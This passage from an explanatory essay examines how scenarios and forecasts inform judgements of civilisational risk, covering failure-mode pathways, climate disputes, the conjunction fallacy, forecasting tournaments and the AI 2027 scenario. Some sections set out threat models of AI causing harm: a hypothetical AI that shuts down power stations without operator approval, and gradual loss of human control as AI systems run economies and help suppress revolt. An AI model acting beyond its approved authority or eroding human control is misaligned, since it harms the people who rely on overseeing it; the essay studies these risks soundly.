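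Finally, the precaution should impose little burden in good times, and people should be able to relax it if the danger turns out to be small. Lost goodwill among honest people is part of that burden, and a rule is more likely to keep their goodwill if it applies to everyone and does not enrich whoever imposed it. A light burden matters most when nobody can estimate the probability of the worst case, because the country may bear it every year without ever learning whether the safeguard was needed.

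In the invented country, the rule about closing accounts does well on most of these points if the judges are independent and residents can pay for an appeal in cash. The minister now proposes a second safeguard, a power to take over the whole network if its owner shuts people out. This power would have helped the border province, but it would also let a future minister take control of every payment in the country by declaring an emergency. Parliament could instead let a court order the owner to reopen accounts. This would deal with the same failure without giving anyone the power to close them.

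## The case for using scenarios to judge civilisational risk

If the court order fails and shops in the invented country close, neighbouring countries can send food and lend banknotes, and parliament will still be there to write a better law. People cannot count on outside help or a second attempt if civilisation as a whole fails. Those who study this risk also cannot learn from a past case, because humanity has never failed before, so they have to work out how it could happen.

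### Three endpoints

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes three outcomes that public debate often confuses. The paper is about artificial intelligence, but its definitions would apply whatever the cause.

| Endpoint | What has happened | What falls short of it |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | No living humans remain | A disaster that kills billions but leaves survivors |
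| Irreversible collapse | People may survive, but they have permanently lost the capacity to keep or rebuild a viable civilisation | A collapse that lasts for centuries and then ends |
| Permanent disempowerment | People have permanently lost meaningful influence over where civilisation is going, and any realistic way to regain it | Handing decisions to machines while people can still take them back |

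The endpoints can overlap, but one doesn't have to lead to another. A large, healthy and prosperous population could still be disempowered. People could recover from a collapse without restoring today's states or technologies.

The second and third definitions require the loss to be permanent, and nobody can observe permanence directly. A historian writing 300 years after a collapse could report that people had not yet recovered. To claim that they never would, the historian would need to explain what was stopping them.

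*Climate Endgame* (Kemp, Xu and colleagues, 2022) avoids this difficulty by using a threshold. It defines global catastrophic risk as the probability of losing a quarter of the world's population, along with severe disruption of critical systems such as food, within years or decades. Kemp and colleagues regard the usual definition of existential risk, based on humanity's long-term potential, as too ambiguous for scientific work because it depends on what people value. Researchers could check whether a disaster had crossed the threshold, though Kemp and colleagues admit that the figure is partly arbitrary. The threshold also doesn't capture whether survivors recover in fifty years or never.

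### Why the judgement needs a mechanism

The argument for using scenarios has three premises:

1. Humanity has never reached any of the three endpoints, so nobody can count how often they occur.
2. Without a count, a judgement about the risk has to rest on some account of how an endpoint could come about.
3. People who write scenarios have to spell out that account, including the mechanism, the barriers that would have to fail, and any weaknesses that several dangers share.

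It follows that an assessment without scenarios leaves out relevant information.

The first premise looks weakest for natural hazards. Geologists can estimate from craters and ash how often large asteroids strike and giant volcanoes erupt. Our species has also survived natural hazards for roughly 300,000 years, which suggests that they pose a small risk in any one century. But to estimate the risk of extinction from the frequency of impacts and eruptions, somebody has to work out what the dust would do to harvests and who would still have food. The survival record is also little help with nuclear weapons or advanced AI, because people have lived with them for such a short time.

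Someone could object to the second premise that many predicted catastrophes have failed to arrive. That is a good reason to be sceptical of the next prediction, but it applies equally to every danger on a list, so it cannot show which ones deserve attention. Expert estimates still need a mechanism behind them. Each expert presumably has one in mind, but others can't check it until the expert describes it.

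Engineers can also describe mechanisms with fault trees and computer models, so the third premise would be too strong if it meant that only scenarios can do this. But somebody must first suggest what to put in those trees and models.

A scenario can lower an estimate of risk as well as raise it. Suppose someone tries to extend the "Locked doors" scenario, in which outages close the supermarkets, until it ends in human extinction. The writer can explain hunger in one country fairly easily, but would struggle to explain why every other country's food would run out too. That difficulty is a reason to think an outage alone is very unlikely to end humanity, though only a weak one if the writer lacks imagination. A complete and vivid story isn't evidence of a high probability, since people tend to find detailed stories more likely than they should.

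### Pathways and barriers

Sienicki and Sienicki call their method a failure-mode analysis. They trace a pathway from an initial failure to one of the endpoints, and ask at each step what would have to happen and what could prevent it. They do not score how often each failure occurs or how easily someone could detect it, as an engineer might.

Suppose many countries use the same AI system to run their electricity grids, and a faulty update makes it shut down power stations. This hypothetical pathway has five steps.

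| Step | What someone would have to show | What could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| The update shuts down power stations | The system can do this without an operator's approval | Testing, and limits on what the system may do |
| The failure spreads | Phones, water and food deliveries depend on the same power | Backup generators and separate regional grids |
| Nobody contains it | Engineers cannot restart the stations by hand while the phones are down | Trained staff with radios |
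| Shortages become a worldwide catastrophe | They last long enough to kill people on a huge scale in many countries | Food stocks and help from places that still have power |
| The survivors never recover | Something permanently prevents them from rebuilding | Surviving people, knowledge, tools and institutions |

Researchers have plenty of evidence about the second step. Blackouts show how a loss of power affects other services, and Sienicki and Sienicki cite models in which linked networks are more vulnerable than the same networks considered separately. None of this shows whether survivors could rebuild. A writer who has carefully documented the first three steps can easily sound just as confident about the last two, so Sienicki and Sienicki insist on separate evidence for every step.

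The number of barriers can also be misleading. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that safeguards that look separate may depend on the same infrastructure or institutions, much as the five banks relied on one screening system. If generators and radios each fail in 10% of crises, they would fail together in 1% of crises if their failures were independent, but in up to 10% if both used fuel from the same depot.

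Some pathways bypass a barrier. For example, AI alignment research tries to make a system behave as its designers intended, but that would not stop a criminal from using a system that follows instructions perfectly. Testers may also identify a danger correctly, but managers may still release the system because they expect a competitor to release a similar one.

Sienicki and Sienicki give no overall probability of disaster. They do show how the parts of such an estimate would fit together:

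P(endpoint) = P(catastrophe) × P(endpoint, given the catastrophe) + P(endpoint without the catastrophe)

The last term covers outcomes such as a gradual loss of human influence. For example, suppose a catastrophe happens in 100 of 1,000 equally likely futures, and ten of those 100 reach an endpoint. If another five futures reach one without a catastrophe, the total risk is 15 in 1,000, or 1.5%. An analyst who studied only sudden disasters would miss a third of that risk.

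The formula also helps avoid a mistake in judging safeguards. Suppose a new safeguard prevents 62 of the 100 catastrophes, including two of the ten that would have reached an endpoint. The total risk falls from 15 in 1,000 to 13 in 1,000, but the share of catastrophes that end permanently rises from 10% to 21%, or eight of the remaining 38. Someone who looked only at that share could mistakenly conclude that recovery had become harder.

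Researchers can measure some of the earlier steps. Sienicki and Sienicki suggest studying how often people detect a specified dangerous behaviour in time, how often they then stop it, and how well essential services recover from a disruption. They caution against applying recovery rates from local incidents to the whole world. A blacked-out city recovers partly because engineers and supplies arrive from elsewhere, and that help might not be available in a global disaster.

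Demanding evidence at every step could lead an impatient official to dismiss the danger as imaginary, because nobody can run an experiment on permanent loss and the last row of the table will always be the weakest. A lack of evidence that survivors would fail to recover does not show that they would recover, so an honest assessment has to leave that step uncertain, even if the earlier ones are well understood.

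### Weaknesses that several dangers share

*Classifying global catastrophic risks* (Avin, Wintle and colleagues, 2018) breaks each danger into three parts: the critical systems it damages, how the damage spreads around the world, and the failure to prevent or limit it. This can show what different dangers have in common, which may be missed when following one pathway at a time. For example, an asteroid strike could become a global catastrophe if people cannot deflect the asteroid and the impact throws up dust that circles the planet and blocks enough sunlight to ruin the food system.

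Avin and colleagues compared eight dangers in this way, including a pandemic, the collapse of ecosystems and the military use of AI. An asteroid strike, a giant volcanic eruption and a nuclear war have very different causes, but all three could block sunlight and lead to mass starvation. A way to produce food without sunlight would help after any of them.

Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a sunlight-blocking disaster this century is 0.01% from an asteroid, 0.2% from a volcano and 1% from a nuclear war. Asteroid deflection addresses only the first risk, while emergency food addresses all three, a combined risk of about 1.2%. Someone who assessed each danger separately might decide each time that emergency food wasn't worth the money. Avin and colleagues add that a measure covering several risks isn't automatically a priority, because its cost and effectiveness also matter.

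Starting from critical systems can also change which events look dangerous. Beard and Hobson describe research on volcanoes that considered what is nearby as well as the size of possible eruptions. A fairly small eruption could do worldwide harm if it disrupted a place where trade routes or manufacturing are concentrated. Ranking volcanoes by explosive force alone would put such a volcano near the bottom of the list.

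Avin and colleagues were less successful with prevention. They mapped the dangers by critical system and means of spread but left out failed prevention, because including it would divide each danger into too many cases. A pandemic that began because a government neglected animal health, for instance, would need a different entry from one that began with a laboratory accident. This is a serious gap for policymakers. Britain's pandemic exercises, for example, identified many weaknesses that officials then failed to repair.

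The classification can prompt researchers to look at combinations that nobody has studied, such as a danger that damages health services by spreading through computer networks. Avin and colleagues acknowledge that even a complete search would not rule out surprises. Their method is better than Sienicki and Sienicki's for comparing dangers and choosing protections, but it is less useful for testing whether a single scenario is coherent. It also stops at severe catastrophe, leaving open whether the survivors would recover.

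### The dispute over extreme climate scenarios

If scenarios contain relevant information, researchers could mislead people by writing too few about the worst cases. Kemp and colleagues argue that this has happened with climate change. They cite an analysis which found that reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, mention warming of 3°C or more too rarely, given how likely it is. They also cite a review of 2,143 papers on climate and health, of which only 9% included a dedicated discussion of more extreme effects or of wider crises involving famine, migration or conflict.

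They suggest three reasons: international targets have directed research towards warming of 1.5°C and 2°C, climate scientists tend to avoid sounding alarmist, and it is difficult to study how one crisis sets off another.

In *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated*, Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie (2022) agreed that scientists should study catastrophes but denied that extreme cases are neglected. About half of the scenario mentions in the IPCC's recent reports on climate impacts refer to two versions of a very high-emissions future that experts now widely consider implausible. Burgess and colleagues thought a more plausible high-emissions future would bring 2.1°C to 3.5°C of warming by 2100 and reduce world output by roughly 2% to 15%. They also criticised Kemp and colleagues for basing projections on a world that has no climate policy and still relies heavily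 on coal in 2100.

In *Reply to Burgess et al* (2022), Kemp and colleagues distinguished high warming from catastrophe. A moderate rise in temperature could be catastrophic for a fragile society, while a large rise might not be if people adapted well.

The two sides were partly counting different things. A scientist can use a high-emissions scenario to estimate wheat losses without asking whether a government would survive the resulting shortage. The count by Burgess and colleagues shows that very high emissions receive plenty of attention, but it does not show that societal collapse does. Kemp and colleagues have better evidence on collapse, although their review of health research mainly covers papers published up to 2013.

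Research on maize gives good support for one step in a pathway to famine. Four regions grow 87% of the crop. According to Kemp and colleagues, the likelihood of losing more than 10% of production in a given year rises from 7% at 2°C of warming to 86% at 4°C. The next steps depend on food stocks, other crops, and whether governments ban exports, which researchers have studied much less.

The reply also uses a calculation to show why the mechanism matters. Kemp and colleagues list five layers of risk: emissions, the Earth's response, the effects on people, the fragility of societies, and how people react. If each layer independently has a 1% chance of a catastrophic outcome, the chance of catastrophe in at least one layer is about 5%.

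That calculation assumes that one bad layer is enough, but high emissions do no harm if the Earth hardly responds. If all five layers had to go wrong, the same 1% chances would combine to one in ten billion. Neither figure is realistic, because a panicked ban on food exports might do great damage even after moderate warming, and because, as Kemp and colleagues point out, the layers affect one another. The two results differ so much only because they assume different connections between the layers, so nobody can sensibly combine the percentages without first describing a mechanism.

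Burgess and colleagues also worried about what people do with frightening scenarios. Mistaken predictions of overpopulation in the 1960s and 1970s contributed to forced sterilisation and abortion in several countries. Kemp and colleagues replied that models of a "nuclear winter", in which smoke from burning cities blocks the sun, had supported disarmament efforts. Scenarios can therefore encourage cruel or sensible policies, which is a reason to examine each remedy separately from the danger it is meant to address, since even a real danger of overpopulation would not have justified forced sterilisation.

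### Slow failures and the people who resist them

Most of these scenarios begin with a disaster, but *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) examines two that do not. In one, from Kasirzadeh (2025), smaller harms from AI, such as manipulation, surveillance and economic disruption, accumulate until institutions are too weak to cope and society collapses irreversibly.

In the same year, Kulveit and colleagues described a gradual loss of human influence. In their scenario, machines replace people as workers and economic decision-makers, AI-generated material transforms culture, and governments run by AI work efficiently without needing citizens to take part. As in the town that lost its buses, people might welcome many of the individual changes. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a similar outcome in which people keep formal authority over machines but can no longer use it, because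 they have lost the skills and organisations they would need to manage without the machines.

Jedlička objects that both accounts include only feedback that makes matters worse. People who lose their jobs or freedoms usually organise, and the conflict can change how a technology spreads. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 partly to demand protection from AI. Jedlička also expects the United States, Europe and China to adopt AI at different speeds and under different rules, which makes a uniform worldwide decline less likely.

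The objection matters because even moderate resistance can change the result. Suppose people begin with control of all important decisions and lose 5% of what they still control each year. The table compares three invented cases.

| Years | Nobody resists | People win back 5% of the lost decisions each year | People win back fewer as their own control shrinks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 8% remain | 50% remain | 28% remain |
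| 100 | 1% remain | 50% remain | 16% remain |

In the last column, people who control half the decisions can win back only 2.5% of the lost ones in a year, and people who control a tenth can win back only 0.5%, which slows the decline but never stops it.

That column is the best reply to Jedlička. A strike works because an employer needs the strikers, and a government that needs taxpayers and soldiers has to keep enough of them on its side. If machines do the work and guard the buildings, angry citizens have less to withhold. Resistance would then be missing from the end of the story because people had lost the means to resist, not because the writer had overlooked it.

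Jedlička concedes some of this. Kulveit and colleagues briefly consider revolt and expect AI-assisted security forces to contain it. Jedlička also accepts that the machine-breakers often had only a brief effect, that a crushed uprising can strengthen the existing order, and that a gradual decline could continue for a long time before unrest interrupted it.

However, the reply works only if people resist late, and the Hollywood writers went on strike while studios still needed them. To make a scenario of slow failure convincing, its writer must therefore explain when people would notice their loss, what they could still withhold by then, and why they would wait. The writer must also explain why no country would keep enough control to help the others recover theirs. Perhaps countries that held back would fall behind their rivals, but the writer would need evidence for that too.

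Jedlička's historical examples show that a smooth decline needs more explanation than the two accounts provide, at least as Jedlička describes them. The examples don't show that resistance would succeed against advanced AI, and adding conflict to the accounts could make the outcome worse, since a government facing an uprising might give its machines more power.

### Giving priority to bad prognoses

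When experts disagree about whether a technology could end humanity, a minister may have no good way to decide who is right. The philosopher Hans Jonas argued in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979) that in such cases the bad prognosis should take priority over the good one, because nobody has the right to gamble with humanity's existence. He also thought that imagining a loss helps people recognise what they value.

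Jonas's rule guides action rather than belief, so a minister can follow it and still accept that the optimistic expert is probably right. Kemp and colleagues recommend a similar approach to climate policy. They call it minimax, but it works like the maximin rule for constitutions, and they consider it particularly suitable when nobody can assign objective probabilities. Jonas's rule and minimax both require scenarios, because a minister can't compare worst outcomes that nobody has described.

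The French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy took Jonas's idea further in the early 2000s. He thought that people often know a catastrophe is possible but don't really believe it will happen, so they do nothing. He proposed treating the catastrophe as a fixed part of the future, in the hope that people would then act to prevent it. The difficulty is that a catastrophe people can prevent is not a fixed part of the future.

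Experiments on premortems, which use a similar technique, give Dupuy limited support, because people found more reasons for a failure but did not reliably do more to prevent it. Participants in a premortem also know they can stop pretending after an hour, whereas Dupuy wanted a lasting change in how people see the future.

The most serious objection to Jonas is that his rule can forbid every option. One proposal for limiting climate change is to spray particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight. Kemp and colleagues report that the typical result might be better than the warming it offset, but the worst result could be more severe. If the spraying suddenly stopped, temperatures would rise abruptly. A minister following Jonas would have to reject spraying because of that danger, and also reject not spraying because of the danger of extreme warming.

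The minister then has to ask which bad prognosis has more evidence behind it and which option leaves more chances to correct a mistake. This weakens the rule, but a government could still use it to prioritise investigating credible pathways to the three endpoints, without letting them automatically decide the policy. For the particles, it could begin by finding out who could take over the spraying if the country doing it stopped, and how quickly they could start.

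## The case against reading probability from a scenario

Adding a detail to a story can never make it more probable, and nearly always makes it less so. Yet a minister who wants to know which of two bad prognoses has more evidence behind it will probably read a scenario for each, and one that explains how each event leads to the next will usually seem more likely than one stated in a single sentence.

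Suppose the payment network in the invented country stops for a whole weekend in 30 of 1,000 equally likely futures. In some of those 30, a flood causes the stoppage and the supermarkets lock their doors. There cannot be more than 30 such futures, because each one includes the stoppage. This is the conjunction rule, P(A and B) ≤ P(B), and it holds whether or not A and B are related. Someone makes a conjunction error by judging a detailed story more probable than a less detailed event that the story includes.

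### The invasion of Poland

*Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) provides the best-known evidence that forecasters make this error. In July 1982, Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the chance that both this and a Russian invasion of Poland would happen.

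The geometric mean of the estimates, which limits the influence of a few very high answers, was 0.14% for the break in relations and 0.47% for the invasion and the break. The estimate for both events was more than three times the estimate for the break, although every future that contains both events also contains the break. The analysts also put the probability of a 30% fall in American oil consumption at 0.22%, but at 0.36% when the question included a dramatic rise in prices. Students put the probability of a flood that drowned more than 1,000 people at 2.2%, but at 3.1% when the question included an earthquake in California as the cause.

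Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people find it easier to judge how likely an effect would be if its cause had already happened than to judge how likely both are to happen. Suppose an analyst thinks that an invasion has a 1% chance of happening, and that relations would have a 40% chance of breaking down if it did. The chance of both is 0.4%. But the analyst has just been thinking about the 40%, and may not lower it enough when estimating the chance of both.

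There is a good objection to the Polish result. Each analyst saw only one version of the question, so none of them contradicted themselves. The analysts who saw the short version may not have thought of Poland, whose government had declared martial law seven months earlier. The longer version reminded the others of a real way relations could break down, which they could reasonably take into account. Tversky and Kahneman similarly describe the flood question as a reminder of what an earthquake could do.

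Under this objection, the analysts' logic was not at fault, but a professional's estimate can still more than triple because somebody mentions one possible cause. A danger that has a scenario will then look larger than an equally serious danger that nobody has written about. The reminder should also raise the estimate for a break in relations from any cause, which must still be at least as high as the estimate for the story. A reader who remembers only the figure for the story has learned something useful but failed to apply it to the broader estimate.

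People also make the error when they see both versions together, and reminders cannot explain that. Tversky and Kahneman asked 115 students whether a man chosen at random from a health survey was more likely to have had a heart attack, or to have had a heart attack and be over 55. Of these students, 58% wrongly chose the second. When the age belonged to a second, unrelated man, only 29% of another group made the mistake. The students seem to have responded to the link between age and heart attacks.

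Some respondents may have read "has had a heart attack" as meaning that the man was under 55. Tversky and Kahneman accepted that this kind of misunderstanding might explain one of their earlier results, so they also used a task without the word "and". Students chose a sequence of colours to bet on in rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. Of 59 students, 63% preferred red-green-red-red-red-green to red-green-red-red-red, although the longer sequence cannot appear unless the shorter one does. The extra green made the sequence look more like what such a die would produce.

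People can follow the rule when someone explains it. In a related version of the bet, 76% of 88 students picked the correct argument over an appealing but wrong one. This is encouraging for planners, who can put the short and long versions of an event side by side and explain why the longer one cannot be more probable.

Scenario writers should be especially careful with motives. In another experiment, students read about a secretive businessman under police investigation and ranked several possible findings by likelihood. One group's list included "killed one of his employees", while another's included "killed one of his employees to prevent him from talking to the police". On average, the version with the motive was ranked as more likely. Good scenario writers look for motives that are reasonable, fairly likely by themselves, and not the first thing that comes to mind. Tversky and Kahneman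 concluded from several problems of this type that such motives add most to a story's apparent likelihood.

### Dangers that make poor stories

Tversky and Kahneman made a second, less-quoted criticism of scenarios. Stories work well for an outcome that needs several likely steps in a row, such as a plan succeeding, but poorly for one that could come about in many unlikely ways, such as the same plan failing. So scenarios can make some risks look too large and others too small.

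Take a story about the payment network in which six things have to happen: a supplier goes bankrupt, the operator buys replacement software in a hurry, the new software has a fault, the backup shares the fault, the shops have no cash, and the government is slow to respond. Suppose each step has an 80% chance once the earlier ones have happened. Each seems likely, and so does the story. But the chance of all six is

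0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 26%.

Now suppose the network could also fail in any of ten unrelated ways, each with a 3% chance: a fire, a flood, a strike, an expired security certificate, a stolen password and so on. The network survives only if it avoids all ten, so the chance that at least one of them happens is

1 − 0.97¹⁰ ≈ 26%.

The risks are equal, but only the six steps make a good story. A writer who covered the ten dangers separately would produce ten dull scenarios, and the ministry might reject each as too unlikely to consider.

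As with the five layers of climate risk, both totals depend on how the events are connected. If each 80% was estimated without assuming that the earlier steps had happened, and all six events came from one common cause, the chance of all six could be as high as 80%. The chance of at least one of the ten dangers striking would be 3% if they always struck together and 30% if no two could happen together.

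The best remedy also differs. Blocking any one of the six steps prevents the whole story, so the operator might only have to run different software on its backup. But eliminating one of the ten dangers lowers the total risk only from 26% to 24%, so the ministry would do better to keep enough cash in circulation to get through a stoppage from any cause.

### When experts imagine too many futures

If a single story misleads people, imagining many might help. The political psychologist Philip Tetlock tested this on experts from his long-running study of political forecasting and reported the results in chapter 7 of *Expert Political Judgment* (2005).

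*Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment*, by Collins, describes an exercise held around the time of Quebec's referendum on leaving Canada. Experts first judged whether Canada would break up, and their probabilities added up to 100%, as they should. They then gave a probability to each of a branching set of more specific futures, which combined separatist election victories, referendum results, economic downturns and different levels of bitterness. Only one of these futures could happen, but their probabilities added up to 158% on average.

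Tetlock divided his experts into "hedgehogs", who explain most things with one big idea, and "foxes", who combine many smaller ideas and change their minds more easily. Foxes were usually the better forecasters, but their probabilities in this exercise added up to 209%. In *Mind Wide Open*, a blog post about the same chapter, the economist Bryan Caplan notes that foxes who specialised in the topic made the largest errors. Tetlock thought that as people explore one vivid and plausible future, they find it harder to keep all the others in mind. Specialists may be more prone to this because they can supply convincing details for any branch. Dismissing most of the odd possibilities protected the hedgehogs.

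People who run such exercises often finish by having participants scale their probabilities to add up to 100%. When Tetlock's experts did so, the foxes' accuracy still fell to about the level of the hedgehogs'. An invented example shows why scaling may not help. An expert first gives Canada an 80% chance of staying together and a 20% chance of breaking up. After considering two ways of staying together and six ways of breaking up, the expert gives totals of 90% and 68%, or 158% together. Dividing both by 1.58 produces 57% and 43%. The expert's estimate for a break-up has more than doubled, mainly because the exercise included more stories about it.

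The experts did a similar exercise on Japan's economy, and Caplan reports that the exercises led them to raise their estimates for events that did not happen. This is fairly weak evidence about accuracy, because it covers only two countries and Quebec voted to stay in 1995 by only about one percentage point. If slightly more people had voted to leave, the higher estimates might have been more accurate, but probabilities that add up to 158% are wrong regardless of the outcome.

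Collins thinks that people who recommend scenarios, premortems and red-teaming should consider these harmful effects. The premortem is less prone to them than the others because participants in Klein's procedure are not asked to estimate a probability. The danger arises if the project manager later treats a long list of causes as a sign that failure is likely.

### A tournament with two kinds of training

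A much larger experiment gave a more favourable result. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, randomly assigned forecasters to receive scenario training, probability training or none. The experiment included nearly 1,600 people in the tournament's first year, which began in September 2011. They answered questions such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office as Italy's prime minister before 2012.

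Both courses took about 45 minutes. Scenario training taught people to imagine new futures, consider more possibilities and use decision trees. Probability training taught them to look for comparable past cases, average estimates from existing models, polls and experts, and avoid common errors such as overconfidence.

Mellers and colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier score, which runs from 0 (perfect) to 2 (worst) and penalises confident mistakes heavily. A forecaster who gives an event a 90% chance scores 0.02 if it happens and 1.62 if it does not. Someone who always answers 50% to yes-or-no questions scores 0.5.

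Scenario training improved accuracy compared with no training, and probability training improved it more. The table gives average scores for questions that stayed open for at least a month, grouped by when people made their forecasts. Lower scores are better.

| | No training | Scenario training | Probability training |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Working alone** | | | |
| First week | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
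| Middle two weeks | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| Last week | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| **Working in teams** | | | |
| First week | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| Middle two weeks | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| Last week | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.19 |

On these averages, scenario training helped most in the first week, when forecasters had little news to go on and may have needed help thinking of what could happen. It made no difference in the middle weeks. The comparison is rough because forecasters chose which questions to answer, and the questions varied in difficulty. Mellers and colleagues adjusted for this when they tested the overall effects of training.

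The result can be reconciled with Tetlock's because scenario training included warnings against predicting too much change, writing incoherent stories, and giving mutually exclusive outcomes probabilities that add up to more than 100%. People who had just learned to avoid those mistakes could benefit from considering more futures without inflating their estimates. Nobody tested scenario training without the warnings, so the tournament cannot show how much of the benefit came from them.

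The experiment also covered fairly short periods. Questions stayed open for 102 days on average and 418 at most. The forecasters did not write detailed accounts of the next fifty years, and the experiment gives little reason to think that writing them improves people's estimates of what those years will bring.

### Scoring forecasts about the distant future

Long-range forecasts can be scored only years after they are made. In 2022, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues returned to forecasts that Tetlock had collected in 1988 and 1997, in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*. The forecasters had estimated how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 they had also considered whether borders would change.

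Experts on nuclear weapons did better than the other forecasters on the nuclear questions, with an average Brier score of 0.034 against 0.057 (on the 0-to-1 version of the scale, where lower is better). Experts on borders and secession had no advantage on the border questions, scoring 0.097 against 0.092. Everyone became less accurate at longer range, and errors grew about two and a half times as fast for borders as for nuclear weapons. So expertise can improve a forecast 25 years ahead on some subjects, but a minister cannot assume it will on others.

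These results come from only 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997, who worked quickly and could give probabilities only in steps of 10%. Since most of the events were unlikely, 65% of the answers were zero. Tetlock and colleagues also checked how much the scores depended on how history happened to turn out. The experts' advantage would have grown if Iran had acquired nuclear weapons before 2022, and would have disappeared if there had been a nuclear war.

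Long-range forecasters also have to combine annual risks correctly. If an event has a chance f of happening in each year, and the years are independent, its chance of happening at least once in T years is 1 − (1 − f)ᵀ. A 1% annual chance of nuclear war therefore becomes 63% over a century, whereas adding the annual figures would give 100% and averaging them would give 1%. Scenarios don't help with this calculation, because a war in a scenario happens in one particular year, and the chance of war in all the other years is left out.

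The nuclear and border questions also differ from questions about civilisation because Tetlock and colleagues deliberately chose changes that were rare but did happen. Three countries, for example, became declared nuclear powers over the period. Nobody can choose questions about human extinction in this way.

### The gap between experts and superforecasters

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute tried to improve estimates of such risks by having people with different strengths work together. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a four-month exercise with 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people who had been unusually accurate on short-range questions. Participants could win prizes for accurate forecasts and persuasive explanations. According to *The Extinction Tournament*, the organisers hoped that the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill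 would lead both groups to the same answers.

Instead they stayed far apart. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median estimates for the years up to 2100 were:

| | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe that kills over 10% of humanity within five years | 20% | 9% |
| Human extinction | 6% | 1% |

The two groups disagreed most about artificial intelligence and least about nuclear war.

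Waiting until 2100 would do little to settle whether the superforecasters or the experts were right. People will be able to compare the forecasts only if humanity survives, and the superforecasters gave that outcome a 99% chance while the experts gave it 94%. Survival would therefore favour the superforecasters by a ratio of 99 to 94, so a person who had thought both groups equally likely to be right would move from 50% to about 51% confidence in the superforecasters.

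Researchers can instead look at questions that resolve sooner. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's shorter-range questions had resolved. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that experts and superforecasters had done about equally well on them, and much better than educated members of the public. Experts and superforecasters were both too optimistic about improvements in climate technology and underestimated progress in AI. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* adds that superforecasters underestimated AI progress more than experts did, and that language models scored much higher than expected on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading.

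The two groups tied overall, so a minister has little reason to prefer either group's estimate of the risk of extinction. The mistakes about AI are more informative, because someone who expects slow progress may give a low estimate of the danger for that reason. But a superforecaster could accept that progress is faster and still think that people would keep control of the machines. The test scores are evidence about how soon powerful AI might arrive, but only weak evidence about whether it would end humanity. To address that second question, the two groups would need to compare their estimates for each step of the pathway.

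### Grading AI 2027

A scenario with dates is easier to check. AI 2027, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes a fictional company whose systems outperform the best human programmers in early 2027. Some of its writers thought this would probably take longer. Their view is consistent with the scenario, because one year can be more likely than any other single year even when the event will probably happen later. Suppose the chance is 20% for 2027, 15% for 2028, and 65% spread thinly over later years. A writer who wants to tell the most likely story will choose 2027, even though the forecast gives an 80% chance that the event will happen after that.

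In early 2026 the writers compared their story with the events of 2025 and judged that progress had been somewhat slower than they had described. Few scenario writers check their work so openly. But writers who grade their own story also decide which sentences count as predictions and how accurate those predictions must be. Some predictions may come true because existing trends continued, which anybody could have forecast. This is a serious problem, because Tetlock found that simple rules for extending recent trends beat his experts. A stricter test would use a list of predictions fixed in advance, have an outsider judge them, and compare their score with that of a plain extrapolation.

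Outside critics paid more attention to the forecasting model that accompanied the story. In June 2025 the pseudonymous writer titotal argued that the model relied on accelerating curves that had little evidence behind them and produced early dates almost regardless of where AI systems started. The AI Futures Project accepted some of the criticism and revised the model.

The writers' grading does not resolve this criticism, because steady and accelerating trends look similar at first. Suppose AI's abilities double every six months in one model, while in another the first doubling takes six months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. After a year, abilities have grown fourfold in the steady model and 4.3-fold in the accelerating one, a difference that ordinary measurement error could hide. After four years, they have grown 256-fold in the steady model and more than 30,000-fold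 in the accelerating one. A scenario could therefore be accurate about its first year even if the reasoning behind its later years was wrong, or miss its first dates by a few months and still be right about the rest.

### Letting forecasts weigh the stories

All these problems arise when one document has to show both what could happen and how likely it is. Planners can give the two jobs to different people. fp21's *How to Predict the Future in Foreign Policy* separates human judgement forecasting, which tries to find and train people who estimate probabilities well, from foresight, which looks for signals of possible futures. Tversky and Kahneman also accept that scenarios can stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome is feasible, but they object to using them as the main way to estimate probability.

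In the invented country, one group could write scenarios without giving any probabilities, and a second group could make the forecasts. Before reading the scenarios, the forecasters would estimate how likely the network is to stop nationwide for more than 48 hours within five years, for any reason. If 50 countries had each run a similar network for ten years, with three stoppages that long in total, the rate would be 0.6% a year, or about 3% over five years. Forecasters who start from this figure are less likely to let a vivid story determine their estimate.

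The forecasters then read the scenarios and look for facts they had missed. In "Locked doors", engineers postpone maintenance. The forecasters ask the operator, learn that its engineers are already doing this, and raise their estimate to 5%. If the operator had shown them records of up-to-date maintenance, they would have kept their estimate at 3%, however good the story was.

Next they estimate how likely a stoppage is to leave families without food. They think most shops would be refusing cash by then in 60% of cases, and that food would run short in half of those. The chance of this whole sequence is 5% × 60% × 50%, or 1.5%. They add 1% for food shortages that a payment failure could cause in any other way, including ways nobody has written about, because otherwise the ministry would be counting only the dangers that make good stories. The total is 2.5%.

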